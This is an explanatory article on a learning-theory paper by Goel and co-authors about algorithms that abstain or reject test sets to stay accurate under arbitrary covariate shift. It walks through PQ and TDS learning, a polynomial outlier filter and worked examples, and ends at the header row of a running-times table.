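# Surbhi Goel and co-authors on learning algorithms that tolerate arbitrary covariate shift

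## What can a learner promise about data unlike its training data?

Supervised machine learning fits a rule to labelled examples and applies it to new inputs. Learning theory can prove that such a rule will rarely err, but the usual proof assumes the new inputs come from the same source as the examples. In practice they often don't, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a program for flagging abnormal lung scans that may miss the signs of COVID-19 if its training scans all date from before 2019.

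*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, by Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan, is about what a learning algorithm can guarantee when the test data may look nothing like the training data. Goel and colleagues presented it as a spotlight at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024. The guarantees are possible because the algorithms may decline to answer. The results are theorems about simple families of rules and training distributions with a known mathematical form, such as the Gaussian bell curve, and do not cover large neural networks.

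An unknown rule f gives every input x one of two labels. Training inputs come from a distribution D and test inputs from a distribution D′. The learner sees both sets of inputs but only the training labels. Covariate shift means that D′ differs from D while f stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). For example, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that US law defines an illegal image by the image alone, so f stays the same for a filter of such images whatever spammers upload. If the law changes, f changes too, and the results below no longer apply.

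### If the learner must always answer

Suppose the training distribution D and the test distribution D′ don't overlap at all. Take two rules that agree on every input D can produce and disagree on every input D′ can produce. The learner receives the same data under both, so it outputs the same hypothesis h. On each test input, h is right under exactly one of the two rules, so its two test error rates add up to 1. Under at least one of the rules, then, h errs on at least half the test data, which is no better than tossing a coin.

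This can happen even when the two distributions look similar. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Evenly spaced points on a line alternate between training and test. Every training point has label 0 and every test point has label 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. The learner considers only threshold rules, which give label 1 to everything left of some cut-off and 0 to the rest. One threshold fits the training data perfectly and another fits the test data perfectly. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the training points as of the test points. Yet with six points of each kind, a threshold that fits the training data gets at most one of the six test points right.

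In the example, no single rule does well on both the training and test data. Theorists measure this with the joint error λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any one rule in the learner's family (its concept class) achieves. Here λ is close to 1. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm that sees no test labels, covariate shift plus similar-looking inputs is not enough for a guarantee, and neither is covariate shift plus a small λ. Stavropoulos (2026) stresses in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that a learner generally can't estimate λ without test labels.

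In the realizable case, where one rule in the class labels all the data correctly, λ is 0. In the general case, called agnostic, there may be no such rule. Realizability alone doesn't guarantee low test error for a learner that must answer everywhere, since two rules in the class may agree on all the training data but disagree on the test data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even with very strong additional assumptions about how the two distributions relate, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the domain gets larger.

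*Learning When to Stop* (2026) presents a choice between restricting the shift and letting the learner decline to answer on some inputs. Much earlier work restricts the shift by assuming that no input is more than some fixed number of times as likely at test time as in training. This assumption rules out a disease absent from the training data.

### Abstaining on single inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues turned that second option into a definition, PQ learning, named after the letters P and Q that they use for the training and test distributions. The learner outputs a hypothesis h, which predicts a label, and a selector g, which decides whether to use the prediction (g = 1) or to abstain (g = 0). With high probability over the samples, two things must hold at once:

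- **Accuracy:** for a random x from D′, the probability that g(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ f(x) is at most ε.
- **Rejection rate:** for a random x from D, the probability that g(x) = 0 is at most η.

There is no condition on D′ whatsoever. Either requirement is trivial alone, since a learner can abstain always or never.

The simplest worked case is an interval on the line, with f positive inside the interval and negative outside. Suppose the training data has positive points at 4, 5 and 6, and its nearest negative points are at 3 and 7. Then everything from 4 to 6 must be positive, and everything up to 3 or from 7 onwards must be negative. Only points between 3 and 4 or between 6 and 7 are in doubt. The selector rejects these, so the learner makes no test errors, wherever the test points fall.

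Now suppose that every training point is negative. The interval could sit inside any gap between neighbouring training points, and rejecting every gap would reject almost everything. The selector therefore uses the unlabelled test inputs and rejects only the gaps that contain more than k of them. The learner answers "negative" everywhere else. The true interval lies inside a single gap. If that gap holds more than k test points, the selector rejects it; otherwise, the learner makes at most k mistakes.

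With n training and n test points, fewer than n/k gaps can be that crowded. Each has probability roughly 1/n under D, so the selector rejects about 1/k of new inputs from D, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error rate is at most k/n. For n = 10,000 and k = 100, both rates are on the order of 1%.

**Rejectron**, the general algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends the same idea to other classes:

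1. Fit a hypothesis h to the labelled training data.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on the training points but disagrees with it on many of the test points not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree, and search again.
4. Stop when no such rule disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test points.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. In the realizable case, the true rule f is one of the candidates and agrees with h on the training data. If h were still wrong on answered points making up more than a fraction ε of the test set, f would qualify as the next c and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training point, so it rarely rejects a fresh point from the same distribution. Error and rejection both shrink like √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension, a standard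 measure of how rich a class is. Without shift the usual rate is the faster V/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no PQ learner can beat the slower rate.

It may seem odd to limit rejections on D when the user cares about D′. But no learner can promise few rejections on D′: if the test inputs are all of a kind never seen in training, abstaining on all of them may be the only safe course. A limit on D still yields a limit on D′ that loosens with the size of the shift. Let R be the set of inputs that the selector rejects. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and "x lands in R" is an event. So

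D′(R) ≤ D(R) + distance(D, D′) ≤ η + distance(D, D′).

With η = 0.05 and a distance of 0.3, the selector rejects at most 35% of the test data. At a distance of 1, the bound allows it to reject all of the test data.

It can also be needlessly pessimistic. Let D be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and D′ uniform on its first tenth. Their distance is 0.9, so at η = 0.01 the formula allows 91% rejections. But no input is more than ten times as likely under D′ as under D, so a second bound from Goldwasser and colleagues caps test rejections at ten times η, or 10%. High rejection rates come from test data in places where training data is rare.

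The accuracy condition limits the share of all test inputs that the learner answers wrongly, not the error rate among its answers. If ε is 1% and the selector lets through only 2% of the test inputs, half of the answers could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. In the earlier case, where the learner answers at least 65% of inputs, the same ε means that at most about 1.5% of the answers are wrong. A user can tell which case applies by counting abstentions, which doesn't require labels.

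### Turning down the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a coarser bargain at that year's Conference on Learning Theory. In TDS learning, short for the paper's title, the learner looks at the unlabelled test set and either rejects it outright or accepts it and outputs a hypothesis for all of it. Again there are two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

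- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its hypothesis has error at most ε on D′.
- **Completeness:** if D′ equals D, the learner accepts.

In the agnostic case, the error bound becomes a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues showed that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

Soundness here covers every test input, so a small answered fraction is no longer a problem. Completeness is weak because it applies only when the two distributions are identical, so a learner that rejects at the slightest difference satisfies the definition. Goel and colleagues therefore add a tolerance θ and require the learner to accept whenever the total variation distance between D and D′ is at most θ. The original definition is the case θ = 0.

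Testing whether D′ is close to D, and accepting if so, is impractical because even in simple cases it requires a number of samples exponential in the dimension d, the number of coordinates of an input. A TDS learner can use fewer samples because it only has to certify that its own hypothesis still works.

A PQ learner can serve as a tolerant TDS learner. The procedure is to run the PQ learner, measure how often its selector abstains on the test set, and reject the whole set if that rate is clearly above η + θ. The PQ learner's bound on test rejections guarantees that a test distribution within distance θ of the training distribution passes. After acceptance, the hypothesis has to answer on every point, including those where the selector abstained. Each of those answers could be wrong, so the total error can reach ε + η + θ plus a small sampling error. For ε = 0.01, η = 0.05 and θ = 0.1, that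 is 16% before sampling error.

### What stood in the way before 2024

The obstacle for PQ learning was computing time. Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule for any labelled data set. This includes the artificial data set Rejectron builds in its second step, in which test points have the opposite of h's labels. In general no rule in the class fits such data perfectly, and finding the best imperfect fit is intractable even for very simple classes.

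Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, worked out exactly how much of that power PQ learning needs. They proved that PQ learning for every training distribution is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to reliable agnostic learning. In that older problem, the training and test data come from the same distribution, but the labels can have arbitrary noise. The learner must find a rule with almost no false positives. The rule's false negative rate must be nearly as low as that of the best rule in the class with no false positives. The learner must also solve the same problem with false positives and false negatives swapped.

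The problems are related because a selector can use a classifier that tells test inputs from training inputs, and reject whatever is clearly test. A false positive is then a training-like input that the selector wrongly rejects, so false positives must be rare. Kalai and Kanade show that running one such classifier on all the inputs can fail. Suppose the classifier must split the plane by a line through the origin, the training points are u and −u, and the test points also include v and −v. The selector must reject v and −v because their labels are unknown, but no line through the origin has u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by predicted label and then runs the classifier within each part, where a line can separate the training point from the point to reject.

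Conversely, a PQ learner can be used to build a reliable learner, so PQ learning is no easier than reliable learning. Given noisy data, the construction uses the negative examples as the PQ learner's training data and the positive examples, without their labels, as its test set. The resulting classifier labels an example negative if the PQ learner does, and positive if the PQ learner labels it positive or abstains.

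Reliable learning looks hard. An efficient reliable learner for conjunctions, rules of the form "these features are all present", would yield an efficient way to learn DNF formulas (an OR of several conjunctions), which has been an open problem since 1984. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, still describe that problem as widely believed intractable. For halfspaces, rules that label a point by which side of a flat boundary it lies on, Goel and colleagues report a belief that the running time must grow like exp(√d), where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 10,000, that is about 10⁴³ steps. Nobody has proved unconditionally that reliable learning is hard in either case.

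The hardness concerns learners that must work for every training distribution. It also applies to TDS learning, because Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that PQ and TDS learning are also equivalent without assumptions on D. An efficient algorithm for halfspaces in either framework therefore has to assume something about D, unless it gets extra help, such as being able to request labels for inputs it chooses. Goel and colleagues assume that D is known and well-behaved, and they assume nothing about D′. Before their paper, the best known running time for PQ learning halfspaces was exponential in a power of d, even with Gaussian training data.

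TDS learners exploited a known D and were efficient, but they could reject test data over a small deviation from D. The general method of Klivans and colleagues compares moments, the averages of products of up to k coordinates. If any moment of the test data is off from its value under D, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a degree-k polynomial to the training labels and predicts by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the moments match, a squared difference that is small on average in training stays small in testing. In 100 dimensions with k = 4, about 4.6 million moments must match.

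High moments are extremely sensitive to rare, distant points. A standard Gaussian on the line has second moment 1 and fourth moment 3. Moving 0.01% of its mass to x = 100 changes the distribution by 0.0001 in total variation distance, so it can raise the error rate of any hypothesis by at most 0.01 percentage points. But the second moment rises by 0.0001 × 100², which roughly doubles it, and the fourth rises by 0.0001 × 100⁴, from 3 to about 10,003. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, this change amounts to one bad record, and the learner rejects the whole set. Goel and colleagues note that, in general, moment matching can reject a distribution whose distance from D is only ε/d^O(k), which shrinks rapidly with the dimension and the degree.

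Outliers are easy to spot and delete in one dimension, but in many dimensions they may be extreme only along some unknown combination of coordinates. Goel and colleagues saw no efficient way to prune a test set until its moments match those of the training distribution D, and they observe that full matching could require removing a constant fraction of good points. Their filter only ensures that low-degree polynomials are not far larger on the remaining test points than under D.

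## How does the algorithm decide which test points not to trust?

Goel and colleagues replace moment matching with a one-sided condition. For each polynomial p of degree at most k, it limits how far the average of p(x)² can rise above its value under D, but not how far it can fall below. A small average does no harm because p represents a gap in the proofs, such as the difference between two candidate predictors.

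Matching is too strict a requirement, as an example that Chandrasekaran and colleagues use for a related condition shows. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. A selector that rejects few training inputs has to keep nearly everything between 0 and 1, so the kept test points average about 0.5, while the mean under D is 0. The one-sided condition holds without any pruning, because no input is more than twice as likely under D′ as under D, and therefore no mean square can more than double.

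### The guarantee

The main technical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns an algorithm that receives unlabelled samples from D and D′, a degree k, and two numbers α and ε between 0 and 1. D must be "tame" (defined below), while D′ can be anything. With high probability the algorithm outputs a selector g with two properties. First, for every polynomial p of degree at most k,

average of p(x)²·g(x) under D′ ≤ (200/α) × average of p(x)² under D.

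Rejected points have g(x) = 0, so they count as zeros in the average on the left. Second,

probability that g rejects an input from D ≤ α × distance(D, D′) + ε/2,

where the distance is total variation distance.

Lowering the parameter α tightens the bound on rejections but raises the factor. At α = 1 the factor is 200, but the bound on rejections is as large as the distance between the distributions, which makes it useless if D and D′ don't overlap. At α = 0.05 the selector rejects at most 5% of D plus ε/2, however far apart the distributions are, and the factor rises to 4,000. A learner can compensate for the larger factor by using polynomials that fit more closely under D, but this takes more computing time.

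Tameness means that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their typical size. For any polynomial p of degree k with mean square 1 under D, the probability that p(x)² exceeds B must fall at least as fast as exp(−c·B^(1/2k)) for some constant c, once B is larger than e^(2k). The Gaussian is tame for every k. So are the uniform distribution on strings of +1s and −1s and all log-concave distributions, including the uniform distribution on an interval. A power law is not tame, because extreme values are common enough that a few points drawn from it can dominate a mean square.

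### The procedure

1. **Estimate mean squares under D.** The algorithm evaluates every monomial (a product of up to k coordinates) at each sample point from D, and averages the products of pairs of monomials. This gives a matrix M from which it can compute the mean square of any polynomial. To guard against an unlucky sample, it splits N points into √N batches, computes a matrix for each, and picks one that agrees to within about 1% with at least 80% of the batches.
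2. **Discard extreme points.** It rejects a test point x if some polynomial with mean square at most 1 under D has p(x)² above B = 4d^(3k)/ε.
3. **Find the worst polynomial.** Among all polynomials with mean square at most 1 under D, it finds the one with the largest mean square on the remaining test points.
4. **Stop or go on.** If that largest mean square is at most about 50/α, the algorithm stops.
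5. **Choose a threshold.** Otherwise it takes the smallest τ for which the share of test points with p(x)² > τ is at least 10/α times the corresponding share of the sample from D.
6. **Remove and repeat.** It removes the test points above the threshold and returns to step 3.

The algorithm computes all test shares and averages relative to the original size of the test set, so removing points can never raise a mean square. It stores each round's polynomial and threshold. The finished selector rejects a new input if it is extreme in the sense of step 2 or exceeds the threshold for any stored polynomial.

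Step 3 covers infinitely many polynomials with one standard eigenvalue computation. The matrix T is built like M, but from the remaining test points. A polynomial with coefficient vector p has mean square pᵀTp on those points and pᵀMp under D. When pᵀMp is held to 1, the largest possible value of pᵀTp is the top eigenvalue of M^(−1/2)·T·M^(−1/2). Multiplying the matching eigenvector by M^(−1/2) gives the coefficients of the worst polynomial. In 100 dimensions with k = 2, the matrix has 5,151 rows.

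The algorithm doesn't judge each test point separately because every point, even a clean one, makes some polynomial abnormally large. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) point this out in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, where they developed the filter that this one builds on. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, even with k = 1, a typical clean point has a polynomial whose square is about 101 at that point, although its mean square is 1. This polynomial is different for each clean point, so the algorithm averages over the test set to find polynomials that are large on many points at once. Because clean points can produce such large values, the cut-off B in step 2 has to grow with the dimension, or it would throw out ordinary data.

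### An example on the line

Let D be a standard Gaussian on the line. Suppose 80% of the test points follow D, 10% are at +20 and 10% are at −20. Take k = 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.005, and ignore sampling error.

The cut-off B is 4/0.005 = 800. At x = 20, the square of a degree-1 polynomial with mean square 1 is at most 1 + 20² = 401, so step 2 keeps the outliers. The worst polynomial in step 3 is x itself. Its mean square on the test data is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 400 = 80.8, which is above 50, so the algorithm looks for a threshold.

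Let q be the probability that a Gaussian point lies farther from 0 than some distance t. For any t below 20, the share of test points beyond t is 0.2 + 0.8q. Step 5 requires this share to be at least 10q, so q can be at most 0.2/9.2, or about 2.2%, which puts the threshold near |x| = 2.3. The algorithm removes all the outliers and about 2.2% of the clean points. The sum of x² over the remaining points, divided by the size of the original test set, is about 0.68, and the algorithm stops after one round. Theorem 3.1 would have allowed it to reject up to 20.25% of D.

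If the outliers are at +10 and −10 instead, the mean square of x is 0.8 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8. This is below the limit of 50, so the algorithm removes nothing. It accepts all the outliers, which make up a fifth of the test set, even though a standard Gaussian point has less than one chance in 10²² of being that far from zero. At α = 0.5 the limit is 100, so the algorithm would keep even the outliers at ±20.

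So the procedure bounds the harm outliers can do to polynomials of the chosen degree, but does not try to detect every outlier. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) note that a later filter of this kind may also leave many outliers, but that the polynomial that matters for learning is large on few of them. A higher degree makes the filter stricter. With k = 2, the points at ±10 already fail step 2, because some quadratic with mean square 1 has a square of about 5,000 there.

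The single bad record at x = 100 that broke moment matching is easier to catch. With these settings it fails step 2 even at k = 1, since 1 + 100² is far above 800. The algorithm discards it and keeps the other 9,999 records, except any clean ones that happen to be extreme.

### Why few good points are lost

Step 2 removes at most about an ε/2 fraction of D. There are at most about d^k linearly independent polynomials of degree k, and the square of one with mean square 1 exceeds 2d^k/ε with probability at most ε/(2d^k). So with probability at least 1 − ε/2, none of their squares exceeds 2d^k/ε at a point drawn from D. Every other polynomial is a linear combination of these, so its square stays below B too.

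The later rounds are cheap because of the ratio in step 5. Each round removes a region that holds at least 10/α times as large a share of the test data as of D. Let r be the total share of D that these rounds reject, and r′ the share of D′. Then r is at most (α/10)·r′. Since r′ can exceed r by at most the distance between the distributions,

r ≤ (α/10) × (r + distance), and so r ≤ α × distance/9.

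With α = 1 and a distance of 0.2, this gives 2.2%, almost exactly the loss in the example. The theorem's weaker bound allows for sampling error.

The ratio also keeps the algorithm from rejecting test data that has only shifted within the range covered in training. If no input is 10/α times as likely at test time as in training, no region can meet the condition in step 5. In the earlier case where the test data fills only the first tenth of the training interval, inputs are at most ten times as likely as in training. At α = 0.1, a region would need 100 times its expected share to be removed, so the rounds remove nothing. Goel and colleagues prove a version of this result that permits a smaller factor, 2/α, and also covers test distributions that are only close to a D′ within that limit.

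The test points do not have to be independent draws. In a second version of the theorem, an adversary looks at a clean sample from D and replaces any number of its points. The algorithm then rejects at most α clean points for each point the adversary planted, plus ε/2 of the sample size. With 10,000 points, 1,000 of them planted, α = 1 and ε = 0.005, it rejects at most 1,025 clean points.

### Why a threshold must exist

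Step 5 would fail if no threshold τ met its condition, but the proof rules this out by contradiction. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under its tail curve, which plots the probability of exceeding τ against τ. If no τ qualified, the tail curve of p(x)² on the test points would lie everywhere below 10/α times the curve under D. The same inequality would hold for the areas, so the mean square of p on the test points would be below 10/α. This contradicts the condition for reaching step 5, which is that the mean square is above 50/α.

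The gap between 10 and 50 leaves room for estimation error. With that error included, Goel and colleagues get a bound of about 22/α, still well below 50/α. Step 2 also matters here because sampling error adds a little to the curve at every τ, and the total stays small only because no remaining point has a square above B.

The same calculation shows that each round more than halves the mean square of that round's polynomial. The mean square is above 50/α before the removal and at most about 22/α afterward, because the condition fails below the chosen threshold.

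### Why the number of rounds doesn't grow with the sample

Each round removes at least one point, so a test set of N points allows at most N rounds. This proves that the algorithm finishes, but not that the selector works on new inputs. The selector contains one polynomial and one threshold per round. If the number of rounds grew in proportion to N, the selector could become complicated enough to fit chance patterns in its sample, and more data would not help.

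Goel and colleagues therefore track the trace of the matrix from step 3, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. It equals the total mean square, on the remaining test points, of a full set of m independent polynomials, each with mean square 1 under D. Three facts limit the number of rounds:

- After step 2 the trace is at most B·m, since no square exceeds B.
- The worst polynomial accounts for at least 1/m of the trace, and a round removes more than half of its mean square. The trace therefore shrinks by at least a fraction of about 1/(2m) per round.
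- While the algorithm is still running, the trace is above 50/α.

A quantity that starts at B·m, shrinks by a fixed fraction each round and can't fall below a floor can go through only about m·log(B·m) rounds, up to a constant. In 10 dimensions with k = 2, ε = 0.01 and α = 1, m is 66 and B is 400 million, so the limit is roughly 2,400 rounds. The limit doesn't depend on the number of test points. In the example on the line, the trace falls from 81.8 to about 1.5 in the single round.

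### What changed from the earlier filter

Diakonikolas and colleagues designed their filter for "nasty noise", where an adversary replaces a small fraction ε of the training examples, both inputs and labels. The loop is nearly the same. An eigenvector computation finds a polynomial with an inflated mean square, and the algorithm removes the points where that polynomial is largest. But their analysis relies on only a small fraction of the points being bad, and under arbitrary covariate shift all of them may be bad.

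The two filters also stop at different levels. Diakonikolas and colleagues keep filtering until every mean square is close to 1, up to an allowance for what a fraction ε of the points could contribute. For Gaussian data, this allowance grows roughly like ε·(ln 1/ε)^k, leaving out smaller factors. At ε = 1%, it is about 0.2 for k = 2, far tighter than a factor of 200, but about 43,000 for k = 10. The other filter's factor of 200/α doesn't depend on k, which matters because a learner needs a higher degree to reach a lower target error.

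Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to how each proof limits the number of rounds. The older proof requires every round to bring the data closer to a clean sample by some minimum amount, which forces the stopping level to rise with the degree, while the trace argument requires no such minimum.

The new filter can improve the error bound even without distribution shift. For intersections of a fixed number of halfspaces under nasty noise at rate ν, the older method's error bound grows like ν^(1/11). At a noise rate of 0.1% that is already about 53%, before any constants, which is no better than guessing. With the new filter the bound is 4ν plus a chosen ε, or 0.4% plus ε. However, the new filter makes learning much slower, because the power of d in its running time, unlike the older algorithm's, grows as the target error shrinks.

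Both filters control only squares of polynomials. The 2025 filter of Klivans and colleagues controls the average of any low-degree polynomial whose average absolute value under D is small enough. A 2026 filter by Chandrasekaran and colleagues also uses the label that the learned hypothesis gives each point.

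## What does the paper prove, for which functions and at what cost?

The filter limits how large polynomials can get on the test points it keeps. To use this limit to bound errors, Goel and colleagues must also relate the unknown labelling rule to a low-degree polynomial. They do this one way for single halfspaces and another way for broader classes, and the running time depends mostly on the degree they need.

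### Boundaries through the origin

The easiest case requires neither the filter nor test data. Suppose D is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin labels every input correctly. This halfspace is determined by the direction w perpendicular to its boundary. With enough labelled examples, the learner finds a direction ŵ within a small distance r of w. It abstains on an input x whenever two directions within r of ŵ would give x different labels. Since w is within r of ŵ, every label the learner gives is correct.

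Changing the direction by r changes w·x by at most r times the length of x. The learner therefore abstains only where |ŵ·x| is at most r times that length. In 100 dimensions a Gaussian point has length about 10, so with r = 0.001 the learner abstains on points within about 0.01 of the boundary, or 0.8% of D. This region widens with distance from the origin, so the learner's answers stay correct even for very distant test points. Goel and colleagues credit the idea to Klivans and colleagues, whose TDS learner rejected a test set if too much of it fell in this region. The running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

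### When nearly all the training labels agree

The boundary of a general halfspace may be far from the origin, at distance t in direction u. At t = 6, only about one Gaussian point in a billion lies beyond the boundary, so a learner with a million examples will almost certainly find that they all have the same label and learn nothing about u. Yet the test data may all lie beyond the boundary. This is the high-dimensional version of the interval example in which every training point was negative.

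The algorithm first checks how rare the rarer label is. If that label's share is above a cut-off polynomial in ε, the learner can estimate the direction u by averaging the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. The components perpendicular to u cancel out. What remains has length 0.11 at t = 2 but only about 10⁻⁸ at t = 6, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially in t². Above the cut-off, t is small enough to keep this number manageable, and the learner abstains where nearby halfspaces disagree, as before.

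If the rarer label's frequency is below the cut-off, the learner gives the common label to every input that the filter keeps. It runs the filter with α = ε/2 and a degree k proportional to log(1/ε). The learner can be wrong only where u·x is at least t. The filter controls every polynomial of degree k, including (u·x)^k, so the learner doesn't need to know u.

For ε = 0.01, t = 6 and k = 10, the average of (u·x)²⁰ under the Gaussian is about 655 million. The filter allows at most 200/α = 40,000 times as much on the kept test points, or 2.6 × 10¹³. Each wrong answer contributes at least 6²⁰, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵, so wrong answers make up at most 0.7% of the test data. With k = 1, the same calculation bounds this fraction only by a number above 1,000, which is useless. When the boundary is far enough away, each extra degree shrinks the bound by at least a constant factor, so a degree of order log(1/ε)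 is enough to offset the factor of 400/ε.

Theorem 4.3 gives a PQ learner for general halfspaces under a Gaussian in the realizable case. It achieves error and rejection rate ε in time d^O(log 1/ε), which is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, whereas earlier PQ learners took time exponential in a power of d. The computation is still large, because a polynomial of degree k = 10 in d = 100 variables has about 47 trillion coefficients, and the filter needs a matrix with that many rows.

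There is evidence that a much faster method would have to work differently. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves that statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, need about d^(log 1/ε) steps to TDS learn a general halfspace, up to smaller factors in the exponent. The proof constructs a test distribution with a small cluster of distant points along one unknown direction, and arranges the other points so that all the low moments still match the Gaussian. A TDS learner has to detect the cluster, which it can't do from low-degree averages. Since a PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner, the bound applies to PQ learning too. However, the proof covers only error targets below roughly 1/d⁴.

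### Sandwiching polynomials

For other classes, Goel and colleagues use sandwiching polynomials, which Klivans and colleagues had introduced into TDS learning. Write the two labels as +1 and −1. A rule f has sandwiching polynomials of degree k if there are polynomials p_low and p_up, of degree at most k, such that

- p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every possible input x, and
- the average of (p_up(x) − p_low(x))² under D is at most a chosen precision σ.

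A decision tree shows how to build such a pair. The tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. If no path is longer than k, the tree is a polynomial of degree at most k. If some paths are longer, we cut them off after k checks, then put −1 at every cut to get p_low and +1 to get p_up. The two polynomials differ only on inputs that reach a cut, where the gap is 2. When the bits are independent fair coin flips, an input reaches any given cut with probability 2^(−k). A tree with s leaves has at most s cuts, so the mean square gap is at most 4s/2^k. For 1,000 leaves and σ = 0.01, degree 19 is enough.

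Sandwiching f between two polynomials, p_low and p_up, lets the filter control the approximation error on the test data. The distance from f to p_low is never more than p_up − p_low, which is a polynomial, and the filter controls its square. It would not be enough for a single polynomial p to be close to f on average under D, because the test data may fall where the approximation is bad, and the filter can't bound f − p when f isn't a polynomial.

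Earlier constructions, many of them from pseudorandomness theory, kept the average gap small. Klivans and colleagues had to show that the average squared gap was also small, because the absolute value of a polynomial is generally not a polynomial.

### From a small gap in training to few errors in testing

The general PQ learner runs the filter once, with α = η/2, to get the selector g. Separately, it fits a polynomial p̂ of degree k to the training labels by least squares, with a cap on coefficient size. It predicts the sign of p̂(x). The test data affects only the abstentions.

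Let f be the rule in the class that achieves the joint error λ. The proof of Theorem 4.6 then takes four steps:

1. **Split the errors.** A prediction can be wrong because f itself is wrong, which happens on at most a fraction λ of the test data, or because p̂ and f have opposite signs. In the latter case (f − p̂)² is at least 1. So the average of (f − p̂)² over the kept test points bounds the share of such errors.
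2. **Replace f by a polynomial.** Going through p_low gives (f − p̂)² ≤ 2(p_up − p_low)² + 2(p_low − p̂)². Both terms on the right are squares of polynomials.
3. **Move back to the training distribution.** By the filter's guarantee, the average of each square over the kept test points is at most 400/η times its average under D.
4. **Bound the averages under D.** The sandwiching condition makes the average of (p_up − p_low)² small. The average of (p_low − p̂)² is small because both polynomials fit the training labels well: p_low is close to f, and p̂ is the best fit available.

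The total error is O(λ/η) + ε with a rejection rate of η, provided the precision σ is a small constant times εη. The running time is polynomial in (kd)^k, 1/η and the number of training examples. (The June 2024 preprint by Goel and colleagues misprints "poly" as "log" in this bound, and the conference version corrects it.) For realizable data, the guarantee also holds if an adversary picks the test points one by one after seeing a clean sample.

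Multiplying the factors in the four steps gives about 25,600 for the constant hidden in O(λ/η). At η = 0.1, the error bound is then below 100% only if λ is less than about four in a million, so in practice the theorem is about rules that fit almost perfectly. A more careful calculation would lower the constant, but λ/η alone is a poor estimate of the bound.

### Why η should be near √λ

Lowering η reduces abstentions but weakens the error bound. Suppose the learned hypothesis disagrees with the best rule on a fraction λ of D. A test distribution can concentrate on a region that has probability η under D and contains all of those disagreements, which raises the disagreement rate to λ/η. A learner that may reject only a fraction η of D can't rule out every region of this size in advance.

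If λ is 0.0001 and we ignore the constant, then with η = 0.1 the error term is 0.1%, but the learner may reject up to 10% of D. With η = 0.001, it rejects at most 0.1%, but the error term is 10%. The two are equal at η = √λ, where both are 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that no PQ learner can do better than order √λ in general, even for very simple classes. The learner has to know λ to choose this η, so someone would have to supply a value from outside knowledge.

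### Accepting or turning down a whole test set

A TDS learner can reach an error of order λ, which is the best possible up to a constant, instead of √λ. Converting the PQ learner into a TDS learner would keep the √λ rate, so Goel and colleagues use the filter directly.

The learner runs the filter with α = 1 and measures what share of the test set it removes. If D′ is within the tolerance θ of D, the filter removes at most a little more than θ of D, and so at most a little more than 2θ of D′. The learner rejects the test set if the measured share is clearly above 2θ. Otherwise it accepts the test set and predicts the sign of p̂ on every test point, including those the filter removed.

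In the worst case, all the removed points get wrong labels, which adds 2θ to the error. The four-step argument applies to the other points, with a fixed factor of 200 where the PQ proof has 400/η. This gives Theorem 5.3, which states that the error upon acceptance is at most O(λ) + 2θ + ε. With θ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0, the bound is 11%. Above θ = 0.25, the bound exceeds the 50% error of random guessing. For realizable halfspaces, converting the PQ learner is the better choice because the resulting bound contains θ instead of 2θ.

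The total variation distance can make a harmless shift look severe. Let D be a Gaussian, and suppose the test set contains only inputs whose first coordinate is above −0.5. This removes 31% of D, so the distance is 0.31. Setting θ = 0.31 would make the learner accept, but with a useless error bound of 62%. Yet the test data contains no new kinds of input, and the remaining inputs are only 1.45 times as likely as before.

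With α = 1, the filter removes almost nothing if no input is more than twice as likely in testing as in training. The learner therefore accepts this test set even with θ close to 0, and the error bound is O(λ) + ε. Moment matching would have rejected it because the mean of the first coordinate rises from 0 to 0.51. The guarantee still holds for a cut at 0, which removes half of D and doubles the density of the rest. A cut at 0.5 raises the density by a factor of 3.2, so the theorem no longer guarantees acceptance.

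### Running times

The table gives the running times that Goel and colleagues report, with the rejection rate η equal to ε for PQ learning and the tolerance θ of order ε for TDS learning. The symbol Õ omits logarithmic factors, and "random bits" means the uniform distribution on strings of +1s and −1s.

| Class of rules | Training distribution | PQ learning | Tolerant TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
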